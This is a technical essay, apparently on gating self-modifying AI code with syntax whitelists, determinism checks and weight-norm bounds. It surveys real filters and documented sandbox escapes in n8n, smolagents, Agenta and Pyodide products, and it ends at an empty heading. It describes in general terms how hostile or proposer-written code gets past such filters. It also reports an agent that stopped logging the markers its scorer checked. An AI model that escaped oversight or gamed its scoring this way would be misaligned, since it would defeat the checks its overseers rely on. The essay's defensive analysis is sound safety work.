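# Sandboxing self-modifying AI code with AST whitelists, determinism checks and parameter norm bounds

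## Self-modifying AI systems and the three checks on their changes

Self-modification is a change that an AI system proposes to its own code, learning rule or parameters (also called weights), the numbers that a neural network learns in training. In 1947, Alan Turing spoke of letting a machine alter its own instructions. Language models now write such changes competently, and research groups use them in loops that produce hundreds of candidate changes in a single run. The part of the system that writes the changes, usually a language model, is the proposer, and the procedure that decides which changes take effect is the gate.

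Three automatic checks take little enough compute that a gate can apply them to every candidate. An abstract syntax tree (AST) whitelist parses a proposed program into a tree of typed nodes and rejects it if the tree contains anything not on a list of permitted constructs. A determinism check runs the program more than once on the same inputs and compares the results. A parameter norm bound limits how large the parameters may become, or how far they may move from a reference setting called the anchor.

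The three checks come from different fields. Whitelists come from language sandboxing, which confines untrusted scripts inside a host program. Determinism checks come from reproducible computing, which aims to get the same answer on another day or another machine. Norm bounds come from robust learning, which studies how much a model's behaviour changes when its inputs or weights do. No single paper seems to have introduced the three together, and the fields address different problems, so it is not obvious that the checks are useful in combination.

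### What a system can change

Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, define a model's harness as the software and configuration that govern its execution, including the prompts, the memory and the loop that controls when it stops. A system can rewrite its entire harness without changing the model. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, started from a frozen language model with two tools, one for shell commands and one for editing files. One part of the program solves tasks, and another modifies the whole program, including itself. On the task of predicting whether a conference accepted a machine learning paper, the median test score rose from 0 to 0.71 over 100 rounds, though some of that gain came from learning to answer in the required format. The system also wrote a small class that logs each generation's scores to a file.

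A learning rule, the procedure that turns experience into new weights, can also be code. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson, 2026) uses language models to write complete update rules for agents that learn by trial and error, and bars the standard mechanisms so that the models can't copy textbook algorithms. The best results were competitive with established algorithms. Here one model writes the rule by which another network learns, which becomes self-modification only when a system adopts such a rule for its own training.

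Some systems modify their own weights. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports that a model with 27 billion parameters diagnosed its own failures and edited the weights behind them without a training run, which raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 problems it had never seen. *Self-WSP* (2026) does something similar with a model of 0.8 billion parameters, which then uses its edited weights to propose the next edit. Other systems involve both code and weights. In *GradReason* (2026), a language model writes programs that update a network's weights during training, and the system in *SIA* (2026) chooses at each turn between rewriting the surrounding code and training the weights.

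These differences determine which checks apply. An AST whitelist can't screen an edit to weights, because the edit is a list of numbers rather than code, and a parameter norm bound can't measure a change to a prompt. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* that a lesson stored deeper in the system, with parameters the deepest level, can influence more decisions and becomes harder to attribute or reverse.

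### The loop

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides an improvement cycle into diagnosis, proposal, evaluation and implementation. Dividing the evaluation stage further helps show where the checks act.

1. Propose. The proposer looks at the current version and at records of how it performed, and writes a candidate change. The running system is still the old one.
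2. Check. The gate examines the candidate without executing it. The AST whitelist acts here. *MoMHa* (2026), which describes a search for better harnesses, puts its syntax check at this point too, though with a list of forbidden constructs in place of permitted ones. If the candidate is a set of new weights, the gate can already measure how far they have moved.
3. Run. A candidate that passes goes into a test environment behind an isolation boundary, a limit that a separate process, the operating system or a virtual machine enforces from outside the program. The determinism check acts here, since it needs at least two runs. If the candidate is a learning rule, the run also produces new weights, and only now does the norm bound have something to measure.
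4. Score. A separate program measures how well the candidate does its task.
5. Activate or discard. If the gate accepts, the candidate becomes the current version, and otherwise the old version stays. Some systems add a further outcome: the one in *Infinity Machine* (2026) holds a change for review if its gain looks suspiciously large.

It makes sense to parse first because parsing a page of code takes a fraction of a second, while training can take hours. Sygkounas and colleagues had to train each candidate rule 25 times to score it, and one generation of candidates took about 30 hours on four data-centre GPUs.

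The system must also be unable to edit its own checks. Otherwise, a candidate may pass because an earlier candidate loosened the rules. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) therefore argues for separating the authority to approve lasting updates from the ability to propose them. Even Zhang and colleagues, who want a system that can rewrite anything, did not let it change the evaluation procedure.

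### A tree, a repeated run and a distance

Here is a learning rule in three lines of Python. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that points in the direction the error grows, so the rule takes a small step the opposite way.

```python
def update(weights, gradient):
    step = 0.01 * gradient
    return weights - step
```

A parser turns this text into a tree. The function definition is at the top, with an assignment and a return statement below it. The assignment contains a multiplication, which contains a constant and a name. A whitelist that permits function definitions, assignments, returns, arithmetic, constants and names accepts the program. Replacing `0.01` with `random.random()` adds a node for the function call and a node for the dot, which accesses an attribute of the `random` module, and the same whitelist rejects the program.

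Suppose the whitelist were more generous and let the call through. The determinism check would then run the function twice with the same weights and the same gradient, get two different answers, and reject it. (If somebody fixes the seed, the number from which a random generator starts, the answers agree and the program passes.)

For the norm, take just three weights, (1, 2, 2). The usual norm is the length of this list as an arrow in space: the square root of 1 + 4 + 4, which is 3. With a gradient of (30, 0, 40) the step is (0.3, 0, 0.4) and the new weights are (0.7, 2, 1.6). If the old weights are the anchor, the distance from it is

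‖θ − θ₀‖ = √(0.3² + 0² + 0.4²) = 0.5,

where θ stands for the new weights and θ₀ for the anchor. A gate with a limit of 0.6 accepts the change and a gate with a limit of 0.4 does not. The length of the whole list has meanwhile shrunk from 3 to about 2.66, so a limit on size alone would have noticed nothing.

Changing `0.01` to `10` shows why all three checks might be useful. The syntax tree keeps the same shape and both runs still agree, but the weights end up 500 units from the anchor.

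### A controller with 240 parameters

The running example is a small neural network from *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026). The network steers a simulated robot across a square, 20 units on a side, with three circular obstacles in it. It takes four inputs, passes them through twelve internal units and produces two outputs, which set the force on the robot. It has 240 parameters: 48 input weights, 144 weights among the internal units, 24 output weights, 12 offsets and 12 time constants. A parameter setting is unsafe if the robot's centre enters any obstacle.

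Scrivens searched 5,000 random parameter settings for an anchor, the safe setting with the largest margin. The margin is the distance between a setting's behaviour and the nearest unsafe behaviour on the tested cases, and the largest was 0.326. Scrivens also estimated the Lipschitz constant, the most that behaviour can change per unit of parameter change, at 44.57. Dividing the margin by this constant gives a radius of 0.0073, and the norm bound accepts new parameters only within that distance of the anchor. The reliability of the radius depends on the Lipschitz estimate. The bound is attractive because checking a candidate's distance took about 0.01 milliseconds, while simulating the candidate thoroughly took 410 milliseconds.

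In Scrivens's experiments, only the weights change. Suppose the system may also rewrite its update function, which starts out as the three lines above. When a language model proposes a new version, all three checks apply to it. The gate parses the code, the test environment runs it twice from the same weights and data, and the gate then measures how far the 240 numbers have moved.

### Sound gates and useful gates

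A gate can fail by accepting an unsafe change (false acceptance) or rejecting a safe one (false rejection). *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) measures these errors with two rates. The first, δ, is the share of unsafe candidates that the gate accepts. The second, the true positive rate, is the share of safe candidates that it accepts, so the false rejection rate is one minus the true positive rate. A gate is sound if it accepts only safe changes, which makes δ zero.

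Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a gate that rejects every change is sound. One of the gates Scrivens tried on the robot controller, a small classifier retrained as examples came in, ended up rejecting every candidate after step 42 of 500. Another classifier, trained once on 200 examples, accepted 42% of the safe candidates but also 37% of the unsafe ones. Even a much lower false acceptance rate is too high when the gate is used repeatedly. At δ = 0.01, a gate that faces 500 unsafe candidates has less than a 1% chance of stopping them all. Scrivens therefore requires that, over an endless run, the false acceptance rates sum to a finite total and the true positive rates sum to infinity.

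The norm bound is conservative, so it also rejects safe changes. Scrivens's standard way of producing candidates adds random noise of size 0.01 to every parameter, and about 19% of the results are still safe. But noise of that size across 240 parameters typically moves the whole vector by about 0.15, roughly twenty times the permitted radius, so the bound rejects nearly all of these candidates, including the safe ones.

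The whitelist and the determinism check don't test safety directly, so the word "sound" needs more care when applied to them. A whitelist can be sound for a property such as "this program contains no import statement". A determinism check establishes only that two particular runs agreed. Useful changes can fail both checks. The score-logging class from *Hyperagents* writes to a file and stamps each entry with the current time, so a strict whitelist would refuse it and two runs would leave different files.

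### Mistakes, shortcuts and hostile code

How useful a check is depends on the source of the danger, and the mildest source is an honest mistake. *LACUNA* (2026), which proposes a type-checked way of running model-written code, starts from the premise that even a well-intentioned model is an unreliable programmer. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) describes a typical mistake, in which a model-written controller kept its internal state in a global variable, so that one call could influence the next. An AST check flagged it. A determinism check might have caught it too, but only with both runs in the same process, because a fresh process starts with a fresh variable. The norm bound is suited to errors such as a misplaced decimal point in an update function. All three checks are therefore useful against mistakes, and several working filters are designed only for that purpose.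 *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) assumes a writer who breaks rules by accident, and *SPEAR* (2026) warns that its sandbox is "not adversarial-grade".

Shortcuts that raise the score are harder to catch because the code does what its writer intended. In *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), a self-improving coding agent was assigned to reduce its own false reports of tool use. One version disobeyed its instructions and stopped logging the markers that the scoring program looked for, so it scored highly without fixing the fault. Such an edit can pass all three checks because it needs no forbidden construct, behaves the same on every run and changes no weights. *GradReason* describes an even simpler case, a program that barely changes the weights but passes the acceptance rule and counts as a saved round of training. Its change would fall well within a norm bound. Selection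 does not always make such cheating more common. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) tested agents on 38 unfamiliar programming problems and found cheating in 55% of them for the starting agent, 39% for a later one and 32% for one later still. Preventing these shortcuts requires better scoring, since none of the three checks examines what the score measures.

Deliberately hostile code is the remaining source, and it does not require a hostile model. An outsider can plant instructions in a web page, a file or a test problem that the proposer reads, and the proposer may then write code that serves the outsider. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) showed that tampered benchmark problems alone can lead self-modifying coding agents to write insecure code on later, innocent tasks. A hostile author can study the whitelist and look for permitted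 constructs that give access to forbidden operations. The determinism check is weaker still, since a program that waits for a particular trigger behaves identically in every test that lacks it. The norm bound holds up better in one respect, because it measures the resulting parameters regardless of who wrote the code, provided that the code cannot tamper with the measurement. But it does not measure what the code did while it ran, such as reading a password file.

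Designs meant to catch mistakes often need revision once their builders consider attackers. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes a filter for programs that operate a trapped-ion experiment. The filter used a blocklist, a list of forbidden constructs, and in adversarial tests hostile scripts got past it by using constructs that were not on the list. The proposed fix is a whitelist, which typically fails by rejecting unfamiliar code rather than by admitting unsafe code. Somebody has to maintain the whitelist, and it will reject some legitimate programs.

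## How an AST whitelist accepts or rejects code

Python's standard `ast` module parses program text into a tree without running it. Most of the filters described below work on such a tree because it is easier to check than text. Suppose a filter has to keep programs from importing `os`, the module that gives access to files and other programs. A text search for `import os` matches harmless comments and misses both `import math, os` and `from os import system`. The tree leaves out comments and represents every import statement as one of two node types. For this reason, *Instruction-Level Weight Shaping* (2025), which describes a framework for self-improving agents, recommends parsing generated code and enforcing a list of permitted modules instead of relying on text patterns alone.

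### The algorithm

In pseudocode, the check looks like this:

```text
parse the source into a tree              (syntax error -> reject)
for every node in the tree:
    its type is not in NODE_TYPES                       -> reject
    it imports a module that is not in MODULES          -> reject
    it reads a name that is neither in FUNCTIONS
        nor defined by the program                      -> reject
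    it accesses an attribute that is not in ATTRIBUTES  -> reject
    it calls something that is not in FUNCTIONS         -> reject
run the program with FUNCTIONS as its only built-ins
```

The loop has to cover every node because a forbidden call can be nested inside a permitted one, as in `min(1, eval(text))`, where `eval` runs a string as code. The gate stops at the first violation, since one is enough to reject the code. It checks names as well as calls because code can assign a forbidden function to a permitted name. The assignment `min = eval` contains no call, and a later `min(text)` looks like a call to a permitted function.

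Python gives every program built-in functions that need no import, including `eval` and `open`, which opens files. The last line of the gate replaces these with its own short set, so a forbidden function is missing at run time even if the tree check overlooked a reference to it. The documentation of RestrictedPython, a Python package for running restricted code, warns that compiling only permitted constructs is not a sufficient sandbox, because the code can still call libraries.

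QDash's *Sandboxed Python Execution* documents a working AST whitelist for code that a language model writes to analyse calibration data from quantum chips. QDash checks the imports, calls, names and attributes in the syntax tree, then runs the program with a reduced set of built-ins. It checks each import again at run time, stops the program after five seconds and cuts the output at 100 kilobytes. It sets no memory limit, because the program shares a process with the server and the limit would apply to the server too. A whitelist of node types can't replace that limit, because an expression such as `'x' * 10**12` contains only constants and arithmetic but needs about a terabyte of memory.

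### Two versions of the update function

Take the robot controller's update function again. Suppose NODE_TYPES includes function definitions, assignments, returns, arithmetic, constants, names, attributes, calls and imports. MODULES contains only `math`, and FUNCTIONS contains `min`, `sum` and a few functions from `math`. The proposer writes a version that shortens the step when the gradient is large:

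```python
def update(weights, gradient):
    length = sum(gradient * gradient) ** 0.5
    scale = min(1.0, 5.0 / length)
    return weights - 0.01 * scale * gradient
```

The line that computes `scale` becomes this part of the tree:

```text
Assign
├── Name: scale
└── Call
    ├── Name: min
    ├── Constant: 1.0
    └── BinOp: Div
        ├── Constant: 5.0
        └── Name: length
```

All the node types are on the list. The program itself defines `scale` and `length`, and `min` is in FUNCTIONS. The other lines pass in the same way, so the gate accepts the program. With the earlier gradient of (30, 0, 40), `length` is 50 and `scale` is 0.1, so the weights move by 0.05 instead of 0.5.

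Another version does a similar job with NumPy, the standard Python library for arrays of numbers:

```python
import numpy as np

def update(weights, gradient):
    return weights - 0.01 * np.clip(gradient, -5, 5)
```

The gate rejects this program at its first line because `numpy` is not in MODULES. The program is harmless, since it only limits each component of the gradient to between −5 and 5.

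Adding `numpy` to the list would let the program through, but it would also permit NumPy's functions for reading and writing files. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, whose generated code builds and edits network weights, permits NumPy, so it forbids `load`, `save`, `memmap` and related functions by name. *SPEAR* permits pandas, a table library that can also read and write files, so it separately restricts file access to a view of the test data and one scratch directory.

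A program made entirely of permitted parts can still invalidate the distance measurement that follows it. If the whitelist includes in-place assignment, the proposer may write `weights -= 0.01 * gradient` and return `weights`. With NumPy arrays, this statement modifies the array that the gate passed in. If that array is also the anchor, the measured distance between the anchor and the returned weights is zero, however large the step was. The sandbox in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* avoids this by giving the generated code only copies of the trained weights.

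### What a call node leaves out

The syntax trees for `sum(x)` and `eval(x)` differ only in the function name. Both consist of a call node with a name for the function and a name for the argument, so a filter that compares only node types must accept both or reject both. Rejecting both would mean rejecting all such function calls, which almost every useful program needs.

Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *STELP*, measured how much each kind of check contributes. STELP validates model-written Python against a configurable subset of the language, then executes it under added controls. The test set contained 164 safe solutions to small programming problems and 470 unsafe programs made from them. A language model created the unsafe programs by inserting one of twelve kinds of fault, such as an endless loop, a call to `eval` or an attempt to read the password file, and human annotators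 discarded any that didn't contain the intended fault.

STELP blocked all 470 programs. It blocked 311 for using a function that was not on the list, 70 for a literal `while True`, and 22 for an import. Only 5, about 1%, contained a forbidden node type. A time limit stopped another 19, and about 30 ended in errors such as a wrong type or an overflow, which look more like ordinary crashes than detections.

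STELP also ran 98.1% of the safe programs. Meta's CodeShield, which looks for patterns of insecure code, blocked 68% of the unsafe programs and allowed 93% of the safe ones. Both comparisons overstate STELP's advantage. Shinde and colleagues built the configuration by hand as the smallest set of permissions that let the safe programs in this same test set run, so STELP would probably run a smaller share of new legitimate programs. They also report that CodeShield supports only two of the twelve kinds of fault. Nobody designed the unsafe programs to get past this list. The result is good evidence that a short list of functions stops ordinary bad code, but it doesn't show how well the list would stop code written by someone who had read it.

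Attributes are similarly hard to check, because the tree for `x.save(path)` contains the word `save` but not what `x` is. `x` might be a plot, a neural network or an object whose `save` method touches no file. *SpatialClaw* (2026), an agent that writes code to answer questions about space and geometry, runs a text search after its tree check to catch methods such as `.save` and `.to_csv`. Python's `getattr` function can also look up an attribute by a name the program computes while it runs, so the name need not appear in the tree. *MoMHa* and *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* forbid `getattr` in generated code.

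### Blocking, permitting, rewriting and interpreting

A whitelist and a blocklist can run the same loop over the same tree, but a whitelist rejects constructs that nobody considered, while a blocklist accepts them. For example, Python 3.10 introduced a `match` statement with its own node type, which gets past any blocklist written earlier but is rejected by a whitelist until somebody adds it. RestrictedPython's *Contributing* guide describes a whitelist that has a separate method for each permitted node type and denies any type without one. For every new version of Python, the maintainers compare the grammars, decide how to handle each new node and write tests for it.

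Both kinds of list decide before the program runs, when the value of `x` in `x.save` is still unknown. A filter can postpone that decision by rewriting the tree. RestrictedPython's *Policies & builtins* page gives roughly this example, in which a program contains the line

```python
x.foo = x.foo + x[0]
```

and the package turns it into

```python
_write(x).foo = _getattr(x, 'foo') + _getitem(x, 0)
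```

before compiling it. Each access has become a call to a guard function that receives the actual object and the actual name, and can refuse. The default guard for reading attributes refuses names that begin with an underscore, which Python uses for its internals, and the `format` method of strings. The program that hosts the restricted code has to supply the guards, so the protection depends on how well its developers choose them. Rewriting also slows the program a little, because it turns every dot and every index into a function call.

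The remaining variant walks the tree and carries out each operation itself instead of handing the tree to the normal interpreter. Hugging Face's *Secure code execution* describes an executor of this kind for its agent library, smolagents. The executor refuses imports that the user has not authorised and caps the number of elementary operations. It also raises an error at any operation that its developers have not defined, so the set of defined operations acts as the whitelist. The documentation calls the executor "certainly not watertight", and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-542* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, records a critical escape from version 1.14.0.

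Pydantic's *Monty* takes the idea further, with a new interpreter, written in Rust, for a subset of Python. The sandboxed program has no access to a file system, network or environment variables except what the host explicitly provides. The interpreter also limits memory and time, so the terabyte string from above raises an error before Monty tries to allocate it. In Pydantic's measurements, a fresh Monty sandbox ran `1 + 1` in 0.8 milliseconds, against 195 for a local Docker container, which isolates a program through the operating system. The comparison favours Monty somewhat, because its sandboxes came from a pool that was already running, while the container started from nothing. Monty's package page still marks it as experimental.

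STELP combines checking, rewriting and interpreting. It first compares the tree with the permitted grammar, then executes the program statement by statement through functions that apply the controls, so it detects some violations only when execution reaches them. Shinde and colleagues show a program that looks something up, stores a result in a database and then tries to open a network connection. STELP blocks the connection, but by then the result is already in the database. Stopping halfway is harmless for an update function that only computes new weights, because the gate can discard the unfinished result. If the code writes to files or databases, it is safer to use a check that rejects the whole program before it runs. Otherwise, the program must run in an environment that the gate can discard.

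### AST-GUARD

The syntax check in *MoMHa*, called AST-GUARD, is mainly a blocklist. It forbids imports such as `os`, `subprocess` and `socket`, calls such as `exec`, `open` and `getattr`, and attributes such as `system` and `popen`, which start other programs. It also requires the candidate to define a class called `Harness` with methods for setting up and running.

The list varies with the task. Tasks in which the harness writes code or database queries also get a tight whitelist of imports. For mathematics, AST-GUARD permits `eval` and `compile`, because a harness may need to evaluate expressions like `3 * (4 + 5)`. This weakens the filter considerably, because `eval` can take any string, and a string appears in the syntax tree as a single constant, so AST-GUARD applies none of its other rules to the code inside. A small parser that accepts only numbers and arithmetic operators would evaluate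 the same expressions without letting unchecked code run.

*MoMHa* reports a structural safety score of 1.00 in all 17 task domains. An earlier system without the AST-GUARD filter scored 0.62 on the seven domains where it wrote its own harnesses. AST-GUARD enforces most of the six checks that make up the score, so a perfect result follows from rejecting code that fails them. Malformed code accounts for most of the gap between the two systems. The unguarded system scored zero on two of the seven domains because its candidates didn't parse as Python, and it lost points on two others for forbidden attributes and missing `Harness` classes.

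### DrugClaw's sublanguage and the problem of loops

*DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about medicines by writing short programs to query drug databases. The programs must stay within a "safe sublanguage" of Python. Nine node types disqualify a program, including class definitions, `lambda` (which creates a small unnamed function), global variable declarations and `while` loops. A program can import only four modules (`json`, `math`, `re` and `statistics`) and use only a short list of built-ins, such as `len`, `sum` and `sorted`. The sublanguage thus uses a blocklist for node types and a whitelist for imports and calls. A proxy between the program and the database tool blocks access to Python's internal attributes.

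Wang and colleagues ban `while` to exclude loops that never end. The ban removes the most common kind, but this program contains only a `for` loop and also runs until the memory is full:

```python
items = [1]
for x in items:
    items.append(x)
```

DrugClaw therefore also needs its time limit, which stopped fewer than 0.5% of calls in the reported runs. No inspection can determine for every program whether it will finish, so some such limit is unavoidable. Designers must still decide how much else to forbid.

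Other designs restrict `while` loops less. STELP rejects a literal `while True`, permits other `while` loops and stops any loop after 100,000 iterations. Its rule also rejects the common pattern of leaving a `while True` loop with a `break`. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* records a warning for `while` loops but lets the program run. The update function above doesn't need a `while` loop, so a complete ban doesn't affect it. A more elaborate learning rule might halve its step until the error falls. This is naturally written as a `while` loop, but a `for` loop with at most 50 halvings would do the same work and would certainly end.

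Very few of these filters are pure whitelists:

| Design | Node types | Imports | `while` loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| STELP, by Shinde and colleagues | whitelist | 8 permitted | rejects `while True`, caps the rounds |
| DrugClaw, by Wang and colleagues | 9 forbidden | 4 permitted | rejects all |
| *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* | unrestricted | 24 permitted | gives a warning |
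| QDash | unrestricted | whitelist | time limit only |
| AST-GUARD, in *MoMHa* | unrestricted | mainly a blocklist | time limit only |

Designers seem to whitelist imports because a task needs only a few of the hundreds of modules, while a useful program may use much of the grammar. STELP's test configuration permits `random`, and *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* permits `random` and `time`, so both still need a determinism check to catch nondeterministic code.

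### Twenty-nine checks on steel-mill controllers

A tree check can detect poor engineering as well as dangerous code. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, a language model wrote controllers for a simulated steel mill, which rolls a hot slab thinner in a series of passes. The controller chooses how much to thin the slab in each pass, how long to wait and how fast to roll. In each of 52 search runs, the model proposed a controller and revised it based on how it performed.

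Each controller goes through 29 static checks in eight groups. Ten cover structure and sandboxing. For example, they require the right function signature and reject forbidden imports, global state and access to internal attributes. The other 19 flag mistakes in the control logic, including outputs that can leave the permitted range, divisions with no guard against a zero denominator, paths that return no value and failure to account for the slab's thickness.

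Some of the 52 runs produced controllers that stored a value on the function itself, as in `heuristic.prev_hr = val`, which carries state between calls as a global variable does. Others accessed internal attributes, which a controller has no evident need to do. A fuller audit covered 174 controllers, 18 from the best of these runs and 156 from a separate search. It found no violation serious enough to count as an error, but 45% of the controllers contained a division with no protection against a zero denominator. The accepted update function above has the same flaw, because it divides by `length`, which is zero when the gradient is zero.

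The checks also raised false alarms. In the best run, later controllers defined small helper functions inside the main function, and the check on permitted names wrongly flagged them. Better controllers tended to get slightly more warnings (the rank correlation was 0.16) because they were longer and had more places to trigger one. The best controller had two warnings from the tree checks, so a gate that rejected code for any warning would have rejected it.

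That controller had a fault that no check reported. The slab was 5.400015 millimetres thick and the target was 2, so 3.400015 millimetres remained to be removed, but the mill could take off at most 3.4 in one pass. The code for the final pass ran only if the remainder fitted into a single pass, so the program skipped it because of an excess of 15 nanometres. The program then requested a pass of half a millimetre. The simulator ignores passes of less than one millimetre, so the slab did not change, and the program repeated the request until time ran out. A test that the slab keeps getting thinner would have helped, but a stricter whitelist would not, because every node in the responsible lines is an ordinary comparison or calculation.

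Other tree checks look for shortcuts. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* describes networks that a language model builds from known rules, without learning from data. Its filter warns about programs that contain more than 1,000 literal numbers, since a long table of numbers may be an answer the model has copied in. It also warns about calls to equation solvers, which a program could use to fit parameters. Counting constants is crude, but it takes one line of code once the tree exists.

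### Speed, reasons and rejected programs

The full audit of a steel-mill controller, which includes the 29 checks as one of its five parts, took a median of 0.05 seconds. STELP, which also executes the code, added a median of 0.19 milliseconds to the normal running time and 520 milliseconds in the worst test case. Loops slow down the most because STELP reapplies its controls on every iteration.

A rejection also comes with a reason that a person or a model can act on, such as "line 1 imports numpy". *SpatialClaw* sends the message back to the agent, which revises its code within the same step. In a test by Shinde and colleagues, a second language model turned STELP's error into advice, and the model that wrote the code tried again. It repaired 90.2% of the programs in fewer than two retries, while about 8% needed more than ten. A norm bound helps much less, since a distance of 0.15 where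 the limit is 0.0073 doesn't show which line to change.

A whitelist can reject legitimate programs, and the published figures probably understate how often this happens. STELP gave the same output as normal Python on all 361 programs in a correctness test, but Shinde and colleagues had first selected programs that were compatible with the whitelist. DrugClaw rejects fewer than 1% of its generated programs, but those programs are short and all do much the same thing. When one fails, the agent falls back on a fixed query function, so the user still gets an answer.

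A self-modifying system can also fall back on its current version, so rejecting one candidate does little harm. The greater harm is that the search never reaches improvements that depend on a forbidden construct, and nobody learns how much they would have helped. How much this matters depends on the task. DrugClaw's sublanguage forbids the class definition that AST-GUARD requires, so DrugClaw's list would reject every valid candidate in *MoMHa*. An update function for 240 numbers needs arithmetic and a few functions, so a very short list may exclude almost nothing useful. A system that rewrites its whole harness needs files, network calls and classes, and a list long enough to allow them excludes much less code.

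Rejection messages that explain why code was rejected can also help a hostile proposer. Each message reveals one entry missing from the whitelist, and after hundreds of them the proposer can work out most of what the whitelist accepts.

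## How syntax filters have been escaped

An escape is code that passes a filter and still gains access to something the filter should withhold. Most documented escapes come from products that run code from users or language models on a server that also stores passwords and access keys. Their filters do the same job as the whitelist in a self-modification gate, although none of these products rewrites itself. Security databases give each publicly known flaw a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number and often a severity score out of 10.

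### Syntax missing from the list

n8n is a platform that links web services into automated workflows. Users can put short JavaScript expressions into a workflow, and n8n ran these in the same process that held the keys to every linked service. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Weird Machine Compositors*, describe the filter on these expressions and a series of escapes from it. The filter parsed an expression, replaced global names with lookups in a table of safe values and compiled the result. To decide how to replace a name, it looked at the node directly above it:

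```text
for every name in the tree:
    the node above is one of 25 listed types  -> replace the name with a safe lookup
    the node above is of any other type       -> leave the name unchanged
```

The standard tree format for JavaScript has 72 node types, so the last line applied to 47 of them. A name below a node of one of those 47 types could keep its original meaning and refer to a real object on the server.

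Cohen and Fogel reported their first escape on 21 December 2025. n8n released a fix within 48 hours, and Cohen and Fogel found another escape on 24 December. n8n shipped nine fixes together in January, but on 7 February the pair found a single expression that defeated all nine. The fixes checked expressions as they ran, but by then this escape had already succeeded, because the filter had failed to rewrite a name inside JavaScript's spread syntax (three dots that unpack a collection). n8n then added the missing node type and blocked several dangerous names outright.

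The filter is written in TypeScript, which can warn when a program doesn't handle every possible case. It gave no warning here because the library that defines the node types left spread syntax out of the group of types that the compiler checked. The default branch therefore looked unreachable, and it did nothing. If that branch had rejected the expression, the February escape would have failed. Some legitimate expressions would have failed too, and users would probably have reported the gap.

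Cohen and Fogel propose measuring such gaps by node coverage, the share of a language's node types that a filter handles. n8n's filter handled 25 of 72, or 35%. Cohen and Fogel found the February escape by having a language model write test expressions for the unhandled types, and they estimate that working through all 47 takes hours rather than months. A proposer could search for gaps in the same way, so it's risky to rely on nobody finding one.

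Node coverage is much less useful as a measure of security. Cohen and Fogel confirmed an escape through one of the 47 types. They rated 2 types as critical, 4 as high, 10 as medium and 31 as low risk, but apart from the confirmed case, they based these ratings on analysis of the syntax. Some types, such as export declarations, can't occur inside an expression. Full coverage would not have prevented the escape of 24 December, which used an ordinary function call, one of the 25 listed types. The measure also assumes that a filter accepts whatever it doesn't list. A whitelist that permits 25 types and rejects the other 47 has the same 35% coverage, but code can't use the unlisted types to escape.

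### Permitted objects that lead to forbidden ones

Agenta, a platform for developing and testing applications built on language models, let users write scoring code in Python. It ran this code on its server under RestrictedPython, with NumPy on the list of permitted modules. When one Python module imports another, the imported module normally becomes one of its attributes. Part of NumPy imports Python's tools for inspecting running programs, so users' code could reach those tools and, through them, the operating system. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-6* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 9.9. Agenta fixed it by removing NumPy from the list, and later versions dropped RestrictedPython altogether.

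The filter applied its whitelist correctly, but one of the entries was wrong. Allowing an object also allows everything a program can reach through it, unless another rule prevents that. Anyone who adds a module to the list therefore has to consider its imports as well as its documented functions. Some filters forbid NumPy's file functions by name, but that would not have prevented this escape, which used a different part of the package.

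The version of the robot controller's update function that called `np.clip` needs only that function from NumPy. The gate can provide its own `clip` in FUNCTIONS and leave `numpy` out of MODULES, so the proposer can limit the gradient without receiving the whole module. The list of permitted attributes also has to stay short, because the weights are NumPy arrays, and an array has a method that writes its contents to a file.

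Even with every module removed and names restricted, code can escape through unrestricted attributes. Checkmarx's *The Glass Sandbox* explains that every Python object, even a string, links through its class to other classes in the running program, and some of those can load modules.

Version 1.14.0 of smolagents had a related flaw. According to *CVE-2025-5120* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, attackers could use whitelisted modules and functions to run arbitrary code. Permitted modules can also do damage without any escape. Hugging Face's smolagents documentation gives the example of an innocuous image library, which a program could use to fill the disk with thousands of pictures.

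### Incomplete and inconsistent lists

A filter can block the links between objects by restricting attributes, but many filters rely on a list of forbidden names, which has to be complete. OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025) describes another escape from smolagents, which did not fully check internal attributes with a double underscore at each end. An attacker had to plant text that tricked the agent into writing the malicious code.

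Some internal attributes have names without leading underscores, including several that expose the state of a function while it runs. A rule against leading underscores would miss them, but an attribute whitelist would reject them along with every other name it doesn't contain.

PraisonAI, a system for running teams of AI agents, had separate lists of blocked attribute names for two execution paths. One path ran code directly and blocked more than 30 names. The default path, called "sandbox", ran code in a separate process and blocked only 11 of those names. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-39888*, the shorter list lacked four attributes that together let code escape the sandbox. Version 1.5.115 fixed the flaw. A single shared list would prevent such differences, as would a test that submits the same programs to both paths and compares the verdicts.

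Lists of forbidden modules have the same weakness. Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*, reports that Vladimir Tokarev and Saar Pearl of the security company Cyera escaped from seven products that used Pyodide, a version of Python that runs inside JavaScript environments, including web browsers. The products could block well-known dangerous modules, but all seven left a standard module for calling compiled code available, and that module gave access to the surrounding JavaScript program. Four of the flaws received CVE numbers, with severities from 8.3 to 9.9. The omission was probably easy to make, since all seven products had it. A whitelist would have blocked the module unless somebody had deliberately added it.

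The maintainers disagreed about the remedy. n8n moved its Python code to a separate runner, some projects archived the affected component, and others replied that whoever deploys the software should isolate it. NixOS's *NIXPKGS-2026-2038* rates a later flaw in n8n's Python syntax check at only 5.3. The separate runner may have limited the damage, or the flaw itself may have been milder.

### Text evaluated twice

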